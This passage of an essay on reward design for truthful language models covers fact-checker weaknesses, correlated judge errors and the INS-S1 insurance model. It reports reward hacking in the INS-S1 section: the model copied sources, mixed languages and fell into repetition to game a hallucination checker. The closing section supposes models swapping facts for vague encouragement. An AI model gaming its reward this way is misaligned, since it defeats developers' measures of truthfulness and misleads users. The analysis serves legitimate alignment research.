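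Contested questions may have no agreed answer to score against. A checker scoring a claim that a tax is fair can only apply the view built into it or the view in the documents it finds. Making the truth score a hard constraint would then put that view ahead of everything else the developer wants, so the strictest rules are the most dangerous on these questions.

### Better checkers

Checking the whole answer solves part of the problem, since the checker can account for the order of events and what the answer leaves out. But Chen and colleagues' Binary RAR checks only for contradictions with the documents it retrieves, so it gives full marks to an answer whose falsehoods those documents don't address. A misleading answer made of true statements may not contradict the documents either.

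A stronger relevance term could reduce padding. Amatya and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims that are both supported and relevant, so that a model can't make up for irrelevance by adding more facts. However, the two researchers who audited the automatic filter agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim. A reward built on that filter would probably teach the model to leave out some useful information.

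Using several checkers sounds safer than it is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine members agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) found that models also share errors in fact-checking, which wasn't the panel's task. They changed numbers or names in true claims and asked three small models to judge the altered claims without any evidence. All three accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number was changed, and 18.1 times as often when a name was changed. If three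 independent checkers each missed 10% of false claims, all three would miss the same claim one time in 1,000. An 18-fold increase would make that about one in 55.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models trusted reference texts, the models no longer unanimously accepted any false claims. Good evidence therefore seems to help much more than extra opinions, although this was a best case in which the right text was always available.

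Another option is to use a trusted checker, such as a human expert, occasionally. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required one on every second step. Few developers could afford human fact-checking at that rate.

### INS-S1 and its growing list of penalties

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, describe what repairing a reward is like in practice. They built INS-S1, a family of insurance models, at the Chinese company Ant Group. To reduce false statements, they used a public checker called HHEM, which tests whether a source document supports a summary of it. The reward went through four versions:

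1. They penalized unsupported content, and the model began copying the source word for word.
2. They added a penalty for copying, and the model began mixing Chinese and English, which seemed to get round the test for overlapping text.
3. They required a consistent language, and the model fell into repetitive sentence patterns.
4. They added a penalty for repetition.

Copying the source scores well under the first reward, since a source always supports its own words. Each later penalty blocked one way of exploiting the reward after somebody had noticed it. People could notice mixed languages and repetition easily, but a warm and plausible falsehood is harder to see.

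The 32-billion-parameter INS-S1 model had an HHEM error rate of 0.6%, against 2.8% for the general model it started from. Its average on general tests fell slightly, from 79.25 to 78.70. The improvement in error rate can't all be credited to the penalties, because the model had also gone through extensive insurance training. HHEM also supplied the training signal, so a low HHEM error rate is weak evidence that the model is more truthful by other measures. In a blind comparison on real customer questions, a larger INS-S1 model with further training had a factuality rate of 92.5%, against 89.6% for a general model with the same further training. That improvement is more modest, though it comes from a different model and test.

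### Limiting the hard rule to checkable answers

Zhu and colleagues also score tasks differently depending on whether there is a known answer. For tasks that have one, such as insurance calculations, a program or a language model checks whether the result matches it, and the reward for brevity counts only if it does. For open-ended questions, a language model scores factuality, professionalism and expression. A developer could likewise make truthfulness a gate or strict priority where answers can be checked, and give it an ordinary weight elsewhere.

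This is probably the most sensible reply, because some checkers are very reliable within a narrow field. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that uses a logic solver to test financial claims against companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 false claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. But even narrow checkers need testing. Gupta and Joshi mention a maths checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

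One reply often contains both statements that can be checked and statements that can't. "Antibiotics don't act on cold viruses" is checkable, while "you'll be glad you asked for them" mostly isn't. If uncheckable statements pass the gate automatically, the model can get its style reward by replacing facts with vague encouragement. If they fail, it can't offer sympathy or advice. A developer could leave them out of the truth score and require the reply to answer the factual question before any of its style counts, but then a relevance judge has to decide whether the reply answered it.
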